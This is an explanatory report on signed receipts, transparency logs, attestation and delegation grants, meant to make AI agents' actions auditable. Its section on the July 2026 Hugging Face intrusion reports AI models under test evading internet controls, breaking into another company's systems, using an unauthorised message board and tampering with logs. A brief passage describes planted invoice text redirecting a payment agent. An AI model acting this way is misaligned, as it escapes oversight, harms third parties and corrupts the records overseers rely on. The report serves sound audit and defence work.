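The auditor also needs to know whose keys may sign a checkpoint. If she accepts any key she trusts for other purposes, another company with a trusted key could delete the last receipts and sign a checkpoint for the rest. Toraman's remedy is a separate list of the keys each agent may use, which the verifier compares with the key on the checkpoint. It is incomplete for a chain shared by several agents, because the checkpoint then confirms only the view of the agent that opened the chain.

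### Public logs and their witnesses

A vendor with the signing key could show different versions of its chain to different parties, which is known as equivocation. In the treasurer's version, receipt 213 is for €1,000. In the auditor's, it is for €50 and there is no receipt 214, so the day's total stays within the limit. Each version passes every check, so the fraud can be detected only if someone compares them.

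Transparency logs are meant to give everyone the same history. The idea goes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed in 1991 that a timestamping service link each record to the one before, so that even the service could not backdate a document unnoticed. In 2013, Google engineers published the design of Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where website owners can look for certificates issued to impostors. Figuera traces the log in Sello to Certificate Transparency.

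The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, as Farley does with the fields of a single receipt. To prove that entry 3 of 8 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines these with the hash of entry 3 and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With a plain chain, the auditor would have to process every receipt from the beginning.

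A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the treasurer saved the root when the log had 6 entries, and it now has 8. The operator supplies the combined hashes of entries 1 to 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. She does the following:

1. She combines the hashes for 1 to 4 and for 5 and 6, which should give the root she saved.
2. She combines the hashes for 5 and 6 and for 7 and 8, then combines the hash for 1 to 4 with the result, which should give the new root.

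If both match, the first six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

But the log's operator could also equivocate by keeping one log for the treasurer and another for the auditor. If each log grew consistently, neither woman would notice until they compared roots. Witnesses reduce this risk by countersigning a root only if it is consistent with the last one they signed. If there are five witnesses and the treasurer and auditor each require three signatures, two versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Figuera credits the idea of witness signatures to CoSi, a protocol that Syta and colleagues published in 2016.

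The June version of Toraman claimed that registering a receipt in a log would be enough to prevent equivocation. The August version withdraws this claim because an inclusion proof shows only that the receipt is in the version of the log that the operator served. Someone also has to obtain consistency proofs and monitor the log, and Toraman does not assign that job to anyone. An offline auditor who gets the inclusion proof from the vendor has even weaker evidence, since she cannot query the log herself. Nobody has yet published a reproducible demonstration of registering Toraman's receipts with an outside log, and the reference implementation omits fields that such a log would require.

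### What a search can leave out

A search can return incomplete results even when the log is honest and has good witnesses. For example, the log might hold twenty receipts for the treasurer's agent but return only ten. Each of the ten would have a correct inclusion proof, but a verifier could not tell from those proofs that the other ten exist.

In Sello, the treasurer searches by the hash of the authorisation token that her agent presented. Figuera identifies three ways she could miss a receipt. The operator might leave it out, deliberately or by accident. The receipt might be in the log but missing from the index that the search uses. This is a concern because Rekor, the log Sello uses, may not support searches by this hash without extra software. Or she might search one log while the receipt is in another.

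He offers three remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed search results | The log signs a statement that the results are exhaustive up to a given size of the log | The statement might be false, although it would then be evidence against the log |
| Full audit | The owner downloads the whole log and searches it herself | Expensive for a large log |
| Several logs | The service sends each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner searches them all | Fails if every log that holds the receipt withholds it |

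The full audit is probably practical for a small log. A Sello receipt is 467 bytes before any proof, so 1,048,576 of them come to about 490 megabytes, though a busy public log would be far larger. The treasurer can compute the root from her copy and compare it with the one the witnesses signed, which would reveal any entry the operator had left out. She can also pick out her own receipts without decrypting the rest, because the token's hash is in the readable part of each receipt. Sello's current version includes none of the three remedies, and Figuera describes its search tool as a way to find receipts, with no proof that it has found them all.

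### Actions that nobody recorded

These mechanisms protect only receipts that already exist. If the agent paid someone through a route that produces no receipts, the chain has no gap and the log has no record of the payment. Figuera calls this the "suppression attack" and considers it Sello's most fundamental limitation, because the owner of an empty log cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere.

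Records can also go missing by accident. In February 2026, OpenAI moved part of its API to a new service without correctly setting a variable needed to publish audit logs, so the service dropped the audit events for that part. OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer, because a separate fault had disrupted the monitoring and there was no alert for a drop in the number of events. A hash chain of the events that did arrive would have passed every check.

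To rule out unrecorded actions, the auditor has to know that every route from the agent to the outside world passes a point that records it. For the payments agent, she might check the following:

- Only the gateway holds the credentials for the bank account.
- The agent's machine can connect to the gateway and to nothing else.
- The gateway refuses to forward a payment order if it cannot write a record first.
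- Neither the agent nor anyone at the vendor can turn the recording off unnoticed.

A receipt cannot establish these facts about the vendor's network, software and staff. A signed statement from the vendor that "all actions are recorded" would show only that the vendor had said so. The auditor would have to inspect and test the configuration, and her conclusion would hold only until someone changed the system.

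Payments are an easier case because the bank keeps its own list. If its statement shows five payments for 12 March totalling €13,300, and the vendor's file has three receipts totalling €11,700, the auditor knows that receipts for two payments, totalling €1,600, are missing. This works only if the agent had no access to any other account. An agent that edits files or sends messages may leave no comparable list.

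Figuera suggests regular "heartbeat" receipts from a fixed group of services, so that a missing one would be a warning sign, but he has not specified how they would work. Heartbeats could have alerted OpenAI to its fault in February, but they would not reveal an agent that kept sending them while acting through a route that isn't recorded.

### Offline chains and outside anchors

The proposals disagree about whether a receipt format should require an outside check on the chain. Sahu's format does not require one because it is meant for regulated and disconnected sites, which may be unable to reach an outside service. Sahu adds that an auditor in a hostile dispute cannot assume such a service is honest. A factory with no internet connection can still produce a chain that an inspector can check with a laptop and a public key.

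*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) requires at least one outside timestamp. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) goes further and has an independent custodian run the log and check that the sequence is complete. That draft expires on 15 October 2026 unless Emirdag renews it. *Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) makes outside timestamps optional.

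Timestamps expose rewritten receipts, but a custodian can also expose deleted ones. Suppose the vendor has a timestamp for each receipt. If it rewrites receipt 213 in April, it will need a new timestamp, and the April date will reveal the change. But it can delete receipts 213 and 214 together with their timestamps, and the file will look complete. A custodian who had already received both receipts would still have them. If the vendor sent 212 and then 214, the custodian would also notice the gap that day instead of in April. But if the vendor stopped sending receipts, the custodian would not know whether the agent had stopped acting.

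Sahu objects only to making every site depend on an outside service. Sahu accepts that a chain alone cannot reveal that its latest receipts are missing, says that anyone who needs to detect this must provide an outside anchor, and lists a signed statement of the chain's length and latest hash as work for a future version. Even a disconnected site could have a limited anchor if an inspector recorded the number of receipts and the latest hash at each visit, though receipts added since the last visit could still go missing undetected. The treasurer's vendor is online all day, so the objection doesn't apply to it, and she should insist on an outside anchor in the contract.

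### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The investigations that followed show how hard it is to establish that a record is complete.

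Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an analysis of "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), was more cautious, covering about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that Hugging Face was "able to recover". These came from the agent's logs on a sandbox, a separate environment for running code, and Hugging Face matched them with its own platform logs. It could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted material in them.

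noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the recovered actions for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Nobody can say what share of the total these figures represent, so the drop on 10 July could mean that the agents did less that day or that fewer records survived. Similarly, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face found no database writes from the machines it examined, which is a narrower claim than saying there were none.

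OpenAI had records from the other side and let outsiders examine some of them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They studied transcripts of what the agents wrote and did, and the contents of a message board the agents had used without permission. Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title, notes that OpenAI chose the period under review, 7 to 13 July.

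Both kinds of record had gaps. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the limits that METR reported:

- METR estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the message board.
- Most transcripts lacked small parts because of resets.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so METR estimated them and tested its method against 20 times that OpenAI retrieved.
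- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR noticed no sign of redaction, but it had to rely on OpenAI's word.

Redwood Research reports that roughly 7% of the transcripts were also successfully falsified in places, always on a small scale. According to the LessWrong post, the number was 96 and may be higher, because the program that searched for false entries missed some. A false entry can hide a missing one, since replacing a real action with an invented one keeps the count correct and leaves no gap to find. Greenblatt adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

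OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

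Signed receipts could have settled some of this. If a recorder beyond the agents' reach had numbered and timestamped each action, and sent a checkpoint to an outside party every hour, METR would have had the times and could have counted the missing records itself. It would have relied less on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete. But the recorder would have captured only actions that passed through it, and these agents had found a way around the controls on their internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists measures that include network protections, confined execution and better monitoring. If these measures work, they will do more to make future records complete than signing each entry could.

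## How much does it matter who signs?

Only the vendor signed receipt 212, so the auditor has to trust the vendor about anything the signature cannot prove. She could ask someone else for a receipt, but each possible signer sees a different part of the payment. The table compares six signing arrangements. In the last, called attestation, a computer's processor signs a statement about the software running on it.

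| Signer | What it can see | What it could falsify | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The invoice, its instructions and the request it sent | Anything in the receipt | The agent, and whoever controls its machine |
| The vendor's gateway | The request, the supplier list, the day's total, its own decision and the bank's answer | Anything in the receipt | The vendor |
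| The bank | The order that arrived and the answer it gave | Its own account of the call | The bank |
| The gateway and the bank jointly | The call that passed between them | Nothing, unless both take part | At least one of them |
| An outside custodian | The records the vendor sends, and when they arrive | The arrival times; it could also lose records | The custodian for the history, the vendor for the contents |
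| Attested hardware | Which software started, and the data that software handles | Little by itself, but the vendor can feed it false data | The chip maker, the software's authors, and anyone with physical access to the machine |

The gateway can provide the most evidence about the April dispute, because it was the only outside check on the agent that received both the supplier list and the payment order. But the company that owns the gateway has to pay if the receipt is unfavourable. Although the bank has no obvious reason to lie about the list, it never saw it. The auditor should therefore want the bank's signature as well as the gateway's.

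### The agent and the gateway

An agent with its own key could sign a receipt for each of its actions. According to Figuera, a format called Agent Passport System works this way. But anything that corrupts the agent can also corrupt its records. If text planted in an invoice causes the agent to pay the wrong supplier, the agent also writes and signs the receipt for that payment. The agent's signature can still help distinguish several agents that share one gateway.

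Moving the key to the gateway protects the record from the agent, as long as the agent cannot reach the key, but not from the vendor. Most of the formats in Figuera's survey nevertheless put the key on the operator's side. PipeLab, which makes a security gateway for agents called Pipelock, ranks signing inside the agent's process as the weakest option and ships a separate signing program that the operator runs. PipeLab still listed signing by an independent third party as a future feature when Figuera wrote.

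### How Sello works

Figuera compares Sello, in which the receiving service signs, to Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its location, encrypted so that only the tag's owner can read it. In Sello, the agent is like the AirTag, and each service it calls is like a passing iPhone.

The bank has to know whose key to use for the encryption, but it has no directory of agents and their owners, and a corrupted agent could supply the wrong key. Sello puts the treasurer's public encryption key in the authorisation token, a pass that the agent presents with each call. The issuer signs the whole token, so nobody can swap the key without invalidating the signature. Figuera found no earlier token format that carried an encryption key this way. The closest he found, DPoP, ties a token to a signing key, which lets the holder prove that the token is theirs.

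When the payment order arrives, the bank does the following:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token and reads the treasurer's encryption key from it.
2. It carries out the order or refuses it.
3. It writes the body of the receipt, with the type of action, hashes of the order and of its answer, the result (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the body for the treasurer.
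5. It adds a readable header and signs the header and the encrypted body with its own key.
6. It sends the receipt to a public log, which returns an inclusion proof.

The encryption in step 4 uses points on a curve, as Ed25519 does. The treasurer has a secret number x and publishes the point X = xP, where P is a fixed point that everyone knows. For each receipt, the bank picks a new random number e and computes eX, from which it derives a key to encrypt the body. It sends eP with the receipt. The treasurer computes x(eP), which equals eX because both are exP, so she can derive the same key. Someone who has only X and eP has no practical way to compute exP.

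The header contains the identifier of the bank's key, the log's address and a hash of the token. To retrieve her receipts, the treasurer takes these steps:

1. She hashes the token and asks each log she trusts for receipts with that hash.
2. She checks that each receipt names the log that returned it.
3. She checks the inclusion proof against a root that the log's witnesses have signed.
4. She looks up the bank's public key in a registry of services.
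5. She checks the bank's signature.
6. She decrypts the body, which fails if anyone has changed the header.

She accepts a receipt only if it passes every check. She needs a copy of the token, but nothing else from the vendor or its agent. The body contains only hashes of the order and the answer, so she also needs the order itself to see what the bank received. Sello lets a service add its own fields to the body, and the bank could use one for the amount, since only she can read it.

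The readable header leaks some information. A stranger can count the receipts that share a token hash and see which services signed them, but cannot tell whose token it is. The vendor's agent has the token, so the vendor can find the treasurer's receipts in the log, though it cannot read them.

The treasurer also has to trust the issuer of the token. If the vendor issues it, the vendor could put its own encryption key inside, but she would notice when she couldn't decrypt her receipts. A second token that she didn't know about would be worse, because she couldn't search for its receipts. It would be safer for her company to issue the tokens and for the bank to accept no others for her account.

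A third party must also trust whoever runs the registry of services, because that operator decides which key belongs to the bank. The registry is currently a signed file at a fixed web address. Figuera calls this a stopgap and expects to replace it with an existing system for proving identities online.

### Measurements on a laptop

Figuera measured the cost of Sello on an Apple M2 laptop with 24 GB of memory. In each of ten runs, his program created and verified 1,000 receipts after 500 practice rounds. The table gives the median across the ten runs:

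| Operation | Median time | 95% finished within | 99% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a receipt | 0.454 ms | 0.954 ms | 1.534 ms |
| Verify a receipt | 0.281 ms | 0.573 ms | 1.034 ms |

At this rate, a bank that handled 1,000 agent calls per second would use nearly half of one processor core to create receipts. The treasurer could verify 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds.

Each receipt is 467 bytes: 112 for the header, 282 for the encrypted body, 64 for the signature and 9 for formatting. The body is 234 bytes before encryption, which adds the 32-byte point eP and a 16-byte check value. A long contract and a one-line payment order give receipts of the same size because the body contains only their hashes.

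These figures mostly cover the cryptography, because Figuera used a mock log inside the same program. They exclude network time and any wait for a real log to process a batch of entries. He ran the test on a laptop that was busy with other work, so a dedicated server would probably be at least as fast.

### Collusion, replay and adoption

Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. If the bank and the vendor work together, they can produce a valid receipt for an order that never existed. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since an invented action would lack receipts from the other services it should have involved. This might work for a business trip, which involves an airline, a hotel and a card company, but a supplier payment may involve only the bank, leaving no other receipts to compare.

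The bank could also invent an order without the vendor's help. It has the token after the agent's first call, and a Sello receipt contains no signature from the agent. If the bank signed a receipt for an order the agent never sent, the vendor would have trouble proving that the order was invented. Sello protects the treasurer from a dishonest vendor much better than it protects the vendor from a dishonest bank.

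A service can also replay an old event by encrypting and signing it again. The new receipt has different bytes because the bank picks a new e each time, so both receipts are valid and look like two payments. Figuera tells owners to count receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, type of action, input hash, output hash and time to the second. A bank could get around this rule by moving the time forward by a minute. The rule can also merge two real events if an agent makes the same call twice in the same second and gets the same answer.

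The practical obstacle is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in his draft of 30 May 2026. He sees no reason for a service to issue these receipts yet, but thinks that could change if regulators required them, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them. Half a millisecond of computing is unlikely to deter a bank, but having to give customers signed evidence they could use against it might.

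### Two signatures on one record

If the gateway and the bank sign the same record of a call, neither can later produce a different version alone. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) offers this as an option, in which the caller also signs the record. For the Brandt payment, the vendor could not later claim its agent had ordered €480, and the bank could not claim it had received an order for €8,400.

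Having both parties sign works only for facts that both know. The bank could sign a record containing the hash of the supplier list, but its signature would not show whether the list was current. Either party can also refuse to sign, and is most likely to do so when something has gone wrong. The auditor should ask about records with only one signature before she discards them.

Figuera describes a similar arrangement in Signet, a project in which the server that provides a tool signs its response with its own key. Yet in his comparison table, he marks Signet as lacking signing by the receiving service and Sello as the only format that has it. He may be assuming that the operator also runs the server, in which case the extra signature would still come from the operator's side. Otherwise the table is unfair to Signet.

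Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, put the signatures in a fixed order. In their framework, AgentBound, a governance service decides whether to permit a proposed action, send it for review or deny it. The parties then sign the receipt as follows:

1. The system assembles the receipt after the service has evaluated the action.
2. The agent signs the contents.
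3. The service signs the contents, the agent's signature and the final decision together.

Suppose the agent signs a request to pay Brandt €4,800, and the service then signs both the request and the agent's signature. If someone at the service later changes the amount to €8,400, the agent's signature no longer verifies, and the service cannot make a new one without the agent's key. If someone removes the agent's signature or replaces it with another agent's, the service's signature no longer verifies. If the agent and the service had each signed only the request, someone could remove one signature and leave the other valid.

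This protection disappears if one company holds both keys. Kaul and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted but assume that the governance service, its keys and its store of rules are secure. If the treasurer's vendor runs both the agent and the service, it can write a new receipt in April and sign it twice in the right order. The claim that AgentBound moves accountability from trusted platforms to "absolute verification" is therefore too strong.

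AgentBound also lets the auditor rerun the service's decision, which may be a more useful check. The receipt identifies the exact versions of the agent's authorisation, its owner's rules and the site's description of the action, so she can fetch them for the rerun. If the service had permitted a payment that the rules forbade, the rerun would give a different result. She still could not tell whether the facts supplied to the service were true. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the framework but have not yet published results.

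The gateway and another checking system could also issue separate receipts for the same action. Farley defines a shared identifier for matching them, a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it requires and the time. The amount and the payee are not separate inputs, so a receipt for €4,800 and one for €480 could have the same identifier. The auditor therefore has to compare the payment details too.

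### An outside custodian

Under Emirdag's proposal, the vendor signs each record and submits it to an outside custodian within five minutes of capture. The custodian returns a signed receipt with the record's position in the chain and the time it was admitted. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. If one company acts as both operator and custodian, Emirdag considers the protection against tampering void.

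The custodian cannot forge a record because it does not have the vendor's key. But it also does not see the payment, so if the vendor's software records the wrong supplier list, the custodian preserves the error. Emirdag proposes keeping the signing key in a tamper-resistant device, separate from the software that captures the agent's actions. This makes the key harder to steal but does little to make the records accurate.

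If the vendor and the custodian collude, they can rewrite the history, and someone who relies only on the custodian's receipts will not notice. Emirdag sees this as a basic limit of any system with two parties. The vendor would probably also choose and pay the custodian, much as companies pay their own auditors. The treasurer could reduce the risk by naming the custodian in the contract and having it send a copy of each receipt directly to her.

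The auditor can check some payments against an outside record herself. Toraman's *Settlement Evidence for Human-Approved Agent Payments* (2026) covers payments on a public ledger, which the relying party reads without going through the payer. The vendor's agent paid Brandt through a bank, so there is no public ledger for this payment.

### Attested hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to reduce the need to trust the vendor's staff. Some processors can encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a shared server, so that the people who run the server cannot read it. If the gateway ran in such a machine, attestation would typically work like this:

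1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into memory. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The gateway software creates a signing key inside the encrypted memory.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the gateway's public key.
4. The auditor checks the report using a certificate from the chip maker, and compares the measurement with the one she expects for the approved software.

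If the report passes, she can conclude that the approved software created the key. The vendor's engineers should then be unable to copy the key or quietly replace the program that uses it.

Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for agent records based on this kind of hardware. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation will govern it. A TRACE record links the environment where the agent ran to the software executed, the policies applied, the data classifications and the tools used. TRACE uses AMD's memory encryption, along with a standard IETF format for attestation claims and SCITT for logging records.

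In such a record, the chip maker vouches that the processor is genuine, and the processor signs the measurement. The auditor then needs to know what the measurement stands for. If the vendor tells her which hash to expect, a match shows her only that the vendor ran the program it said it would run. To find out what the program does, she or someone she trusts has to inspect the source code, build the program from it and get the same measurement. Even then, the report would not show whether the supplier list was up to date.

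Identifying the AI model is harder than identifying the gateway. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are usually in files that a program loads after the machine has started. The initial measurement does not cover these files, so the measured software has to record them separately, for example by hashing the weights and adding the hash to the record. Many agents also send their requests to a model on another company's servers. The vendor's processor can then attest to the program that sent the request, but the other company would need its own attested hardware to show which model answered.

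OPAQUE correctly argues that having a model's weights and controlling the servers does not prove that "an approved model ran unmodified". But the summary in Infosecurity Magazine does not list the model or its weights among what a TRACE record covers. The treasurer should ask the vendor whether its records contain a hash of the weights, and which processor attested to it. Even if they do, the hash would only identify a file and would not show how well the model handles invoices.

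Attestation also fails if someone extracts the processor's own key, because they can then sign a false report that approved software is running on secure hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted such keys from commercial processors. The manufacturers replied that their protections were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. This matters most if the vendor keeps the servers in its own building, because the treasurer is then relying on the hardware to protect her from the people who have physical access to it.

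An auditor should not assume that a valid receipt comes with attestation. Sirkkavaara's *Vaara Receipt* (2026), for example, describes a format that a verifier can check with or without trusted hardware.

### When is a second signature independent?

Suppose the vendor's gateway asks an account-checking company whether the account number on the invoice belongs to Brandt. The company says yes, and the gateway adds this to receipt 212 as evidence for its decision. Farley has a field for such evidence, but the vendor controls everything in it, including the name of the company. The auditor may count the evidence as independent only if it meets four conditions:

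| Condition | What the vendor could do without it |
|---|---|
| The evidence includes the outside company's own signature | Type in the company's name |
| The auditor gets the company's public key independently, and its identifier matches the one in the evidence | Supply a key of its own under the company's name |
| Her own information shows that someone other than the receipt's signer controls the key | Sign the evidence itself with a second key |
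| The signature fits the evidence under that key | Copy the company's key identifier and add a meaningless signature |

Even evidence that meets all four conditions supports only the statement the outside company signed. In Farley's format, that statement contains the type of evidence, a reference to what the company checked, the result and, if supplied, the date. It contains nothing from the receipt, and the company may not know that invoice 3391 exists. The vendor could therefore attach the same signed statement to every payment to Brandt, and the auditor has to judge whether a January check is recent enough for a March payment.

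The condition about control is the one that cryptography cannot verify. Suppose the vendor adds a "compliance monitor" that signs every receipt after the gateway does, with a different key. The January contract lists both public keys, and both signatures on receipt 212 are valid. These signatures don't give the auditor two independent pieces of evidence for the supplier list, because the vendor owns both systems. If it wants a different receipt in April, one manager can tell both teams to sign it.

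Suppose, for illustration, that a company in the vendor's position would falsify its records in one dispute out of 100. If an unrelated, equally dishonest company provided the second signature and acted independently, both would falsify their records in about one dispute out of 10,000. If the vendor owns both keys, the figure stays at one in 100, because a single decision covers both signatures.

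Using separate keys improves the vendor's own security. A thief who copied the gateway's key on 20 March could not produce the monitor's signature, and neither could a dishonest engineer with access only to the gateway. But the treasurer's dispute is with the vendor itself, which controls both keys, so the monitor's signature does not independently confirm the gateway's.

Toraman offers a scale for describing how two signers are related. It is guidance in the August version, with no binding requirements, and Toraman intends it for signed statements about the outcome of an action. It works just as well for the vendor's second signature:

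| Toraman's term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SAME_SIGNING_KEY | One key made both signatures | The monitor uses the gateway's key under another name |
| SAME_ADMINISTRATIVE_PARTY | Different keys under one administrative registry | One team at the vendor manages both keys |
| SEPARATE_ROLE_SAME_ORGANIZATION | Different authorised purposes within one organisation | The vendor's payments team has one key and its compliance department the other |
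| INDEPENDENT_ORGANIZATION | Different organisations, as established by the verifier's own information | The vendor has one key and the bank the other |
| UNKNOWN | The verifier's information does not establish the relationship | The auditor cannot find out who owns the second key |

Only INDEPENDENT_ORGANIZATION satisfies a request for independent evidence. The verifier must work out the relationship from its own information, because a vendor can easily describe its own monitor as independent. It must also compare the keys themselves, since one key can appear under two names. Toraman advises against offering a result that a program cannot establish. None of the programs in the draft can establish that two organisations are independent, so the auditor would have to check company registers, contracts and who can give orders to the people holding the keys.

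An outside signer can also be independent of one party but not another. Toraman would compare the signer separately with whoever requested the action and whoever approved it. A confirmation from the treasurer's accounting system would be independent of the vendor, but not of the treasurer, who wants her money back. The bank is probably independent of both, although the auditor should check whether it owns part of the vendor or earns a commission for recommending the agent to its customers.

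## Does the receipt show that the principal authorised this action?

Receipt 212 lists the agent's limits, but the vendor's gateway wrote them. To find out whether the treasurer set those limits, the auditor needs something the treasurer signed herself.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say that a grant of authority should let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions the action needs. They think granting this authority need not differ much from giving a calendar application access to someone's calendar, though an agent's autonomy calls for more care.

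A payment often depends on several grants. Suppose the company lets the treasurer pay suppliers, she delegates part of that authority to the payments agent, and the payments agent hands tooling invoices to a second agent:

| Grant | From | To | Limits | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Company | Treasurer | Any supplier; up to €50,000 a payment | 31 December 2026 |
| B | Treasurer | Payments agent | Listed suppliers; up to €5,000 a payment and €12,000 a day | 31 March 2026 |
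| C | Payments agent | Tooling agent | Brandt and two other listed suppliers; up to €5,000 a payment and €6,000 a day | 15 March 2026 |

The tooling agent had authority to pay Brandt if the chain passes this test:

1. Every grant has a valid signature, made with a key that the auditor can connect to the party granting the authority.
2. No grant is wider than the one above it.
3. The payment falls within all the grants at the moment the agent makes it.

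A payment of €4,800 to Brandt on 12 March passes. The same payment on 20 March fails because grant C has ended, even though A and B are still in force.

A grant that was narrow enough when it was signed can also become too wide later. If the treasurer removes Brandt from her list on 10 March, grant C still names Brandt, so on 12 March grant C permits a payment that grant B forbids. The auditor therefore has to compare the grants as they stood at 14:05:31 on 12 March, which requires a record of every change to them with timestamps she can trust.

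### Signing before the agent starts

In the Delegation Receipt Protocol, Nelson has the user sign the grant before the agent does anything. The protocol calls this grant a "delegation receipt", but it records a permission, whereas receipt 212 records an action. For the treasurer, it would work like this:

1. The vendor shows her the instructions it will give the agent, with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window.
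2. She reviews them and signs the grant with her own key. The grant includes a hash of the vendor's instructions.
3. An append-only log records the grant with an outside timestamp and returns a proof of inclusion.
4. The agent may start once it has the proof.

Before each action, the agent runs up to 15 checks, starting with whether anyone has revoked the grant. It also checks the signature, the time window, the permissions, the prohibitions and whether the vendor's current instructions still match the hash. If any check fails, the agent must stop, and the vendor may not override it. But the agent runs on the vendor's machines, so a dishonest vendor could remove the checks. The auditor should repeat as many of them as she can. Because the signature check uses the key inside the grant, she should also get the treasurer's public key from the company.

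The hash of the instructions could be useful in April. If the vendor told the agent in March to pay overdue invoices without consulting the list, those instructions would not match the ones the treasurer approved. The public log holds the approved hash, but the auditor also needs the instructions the agent received, and the vendor supplies those. The vendor could show the checking program one text and the agent another. Nelson's claim that the log can prove any such deviation without further trust is therefore too strong. The protocol has an optional check based on attested hardware, which would make such a substitution harder.

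The protocol also handles the treasurer's money limits poorly, because each permission consists of an operation and a resource, such as "execute" and "payments/brandt", with no field for an amount. She could put €5,000 in the grant's optional metadata, and her signature would cover it, but verifiers must ignore metadata they do not recognise. The signed grant might therefore prove that she allowed payments to Brandt while leaving both limits to other software.

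The draft is also inconsistent about whether an agent can reuse a grant. One passage blocks a grant only while another check of the same grant is running, but the pseudocode rejects any grant the agent has already presented in the same session, which would stop the agent after its first payment.

A user may not know in advance which permissions an agent needs, so Nelson suggests a trial run with mock data. Software records every operation the agent attempts and drafts a list of permissions for the user to review. The draft denies payments unless the user changes it. A guided mode observes the agent, drafts the permissions and approves them automatically, and the metadata listed for these grants do not show whether a person reviewed the draft.

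### Withdrawing a grant

The April dispute depends on whether the treasurer withdrew permission to pay Brandt before the payment. Under Nelson's protocol, she would sign a revocation of the old grant, publish it in the log, and sign a new grant without Brandt. Actions before the revocation's log time remain valid, and later ones must fail. If she had done this on 10 March, the auditor could settle the question quickly. If she clicked "remove" on the vendor's website instead, the vendor may hold the only record of it.

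Revocation takes time to reach the software that enforces it. Nelson recommends that real-time systems check the log every 60 seconds. If the treasurer's revocation entered the log at 14:05:00, a gateway that had last checked at 14:04:50 could still allow the payment at 14:05:31. The payment would be unauthorised even though the vendor had followed the recommendation, so the contract should say who bears the loss.

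A verifier without a network connection can skip the revocation check unless the user has marked the grant as requiring it. If it skips the check, it must state this in the result. An auditor who sees "permit" in such a result should consult the log before relying on it.

### Passing authority to a second agent

Nelson lets an agent grant part of its authority to another agent without a new signature from the user. The second grant must be strictly narrower than the first, expire no later, and keep every prohibition. By default, the user must sign again after three levels of delegation.

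A verifier that followed the draft's algorithm exactly would miss several problems. When the tooling agent presents grant C, the algorithm checks the signature on grant B but not whether the treasurer has revoked B. Revoking B leaves C in force unless she also chooses to revoke the grants below B. The algorithm also compares C only with B, and would compare B with the grant above it only if someone presented B itself to authorise an action. The auditor should therefore check every grant in the chain for revocation and compare each one with the grant above it.

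The most serious problem is that the algorithm checks the first agent's signature on the hand-off only if there is one. As written, the parent check would not stop a stranger who copied grant B's identifier from the log, wrote himself a narrower grant, signed it with his own key and omitted the hand-off signature. Fixing this requires making the hand-off signature compulsory and naming the agent's own key in the treasurer's grant. The algorithm checks that signature with the public key in the parent grant, but the key in grant B is the treasurer's, and the payments agent should not have her private key.

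### AP2's open and closed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does name the agent's key. Google introduced AP2 in 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026, and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed authorisation a mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may make a purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

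Each kind of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before anyone knows the exact purchase, and a closed mandate authorises one purchase. According to a summary by the company Eco, an open payment mandate can limit the budget, payees, payment instruments, amounts, dates and recurrence.

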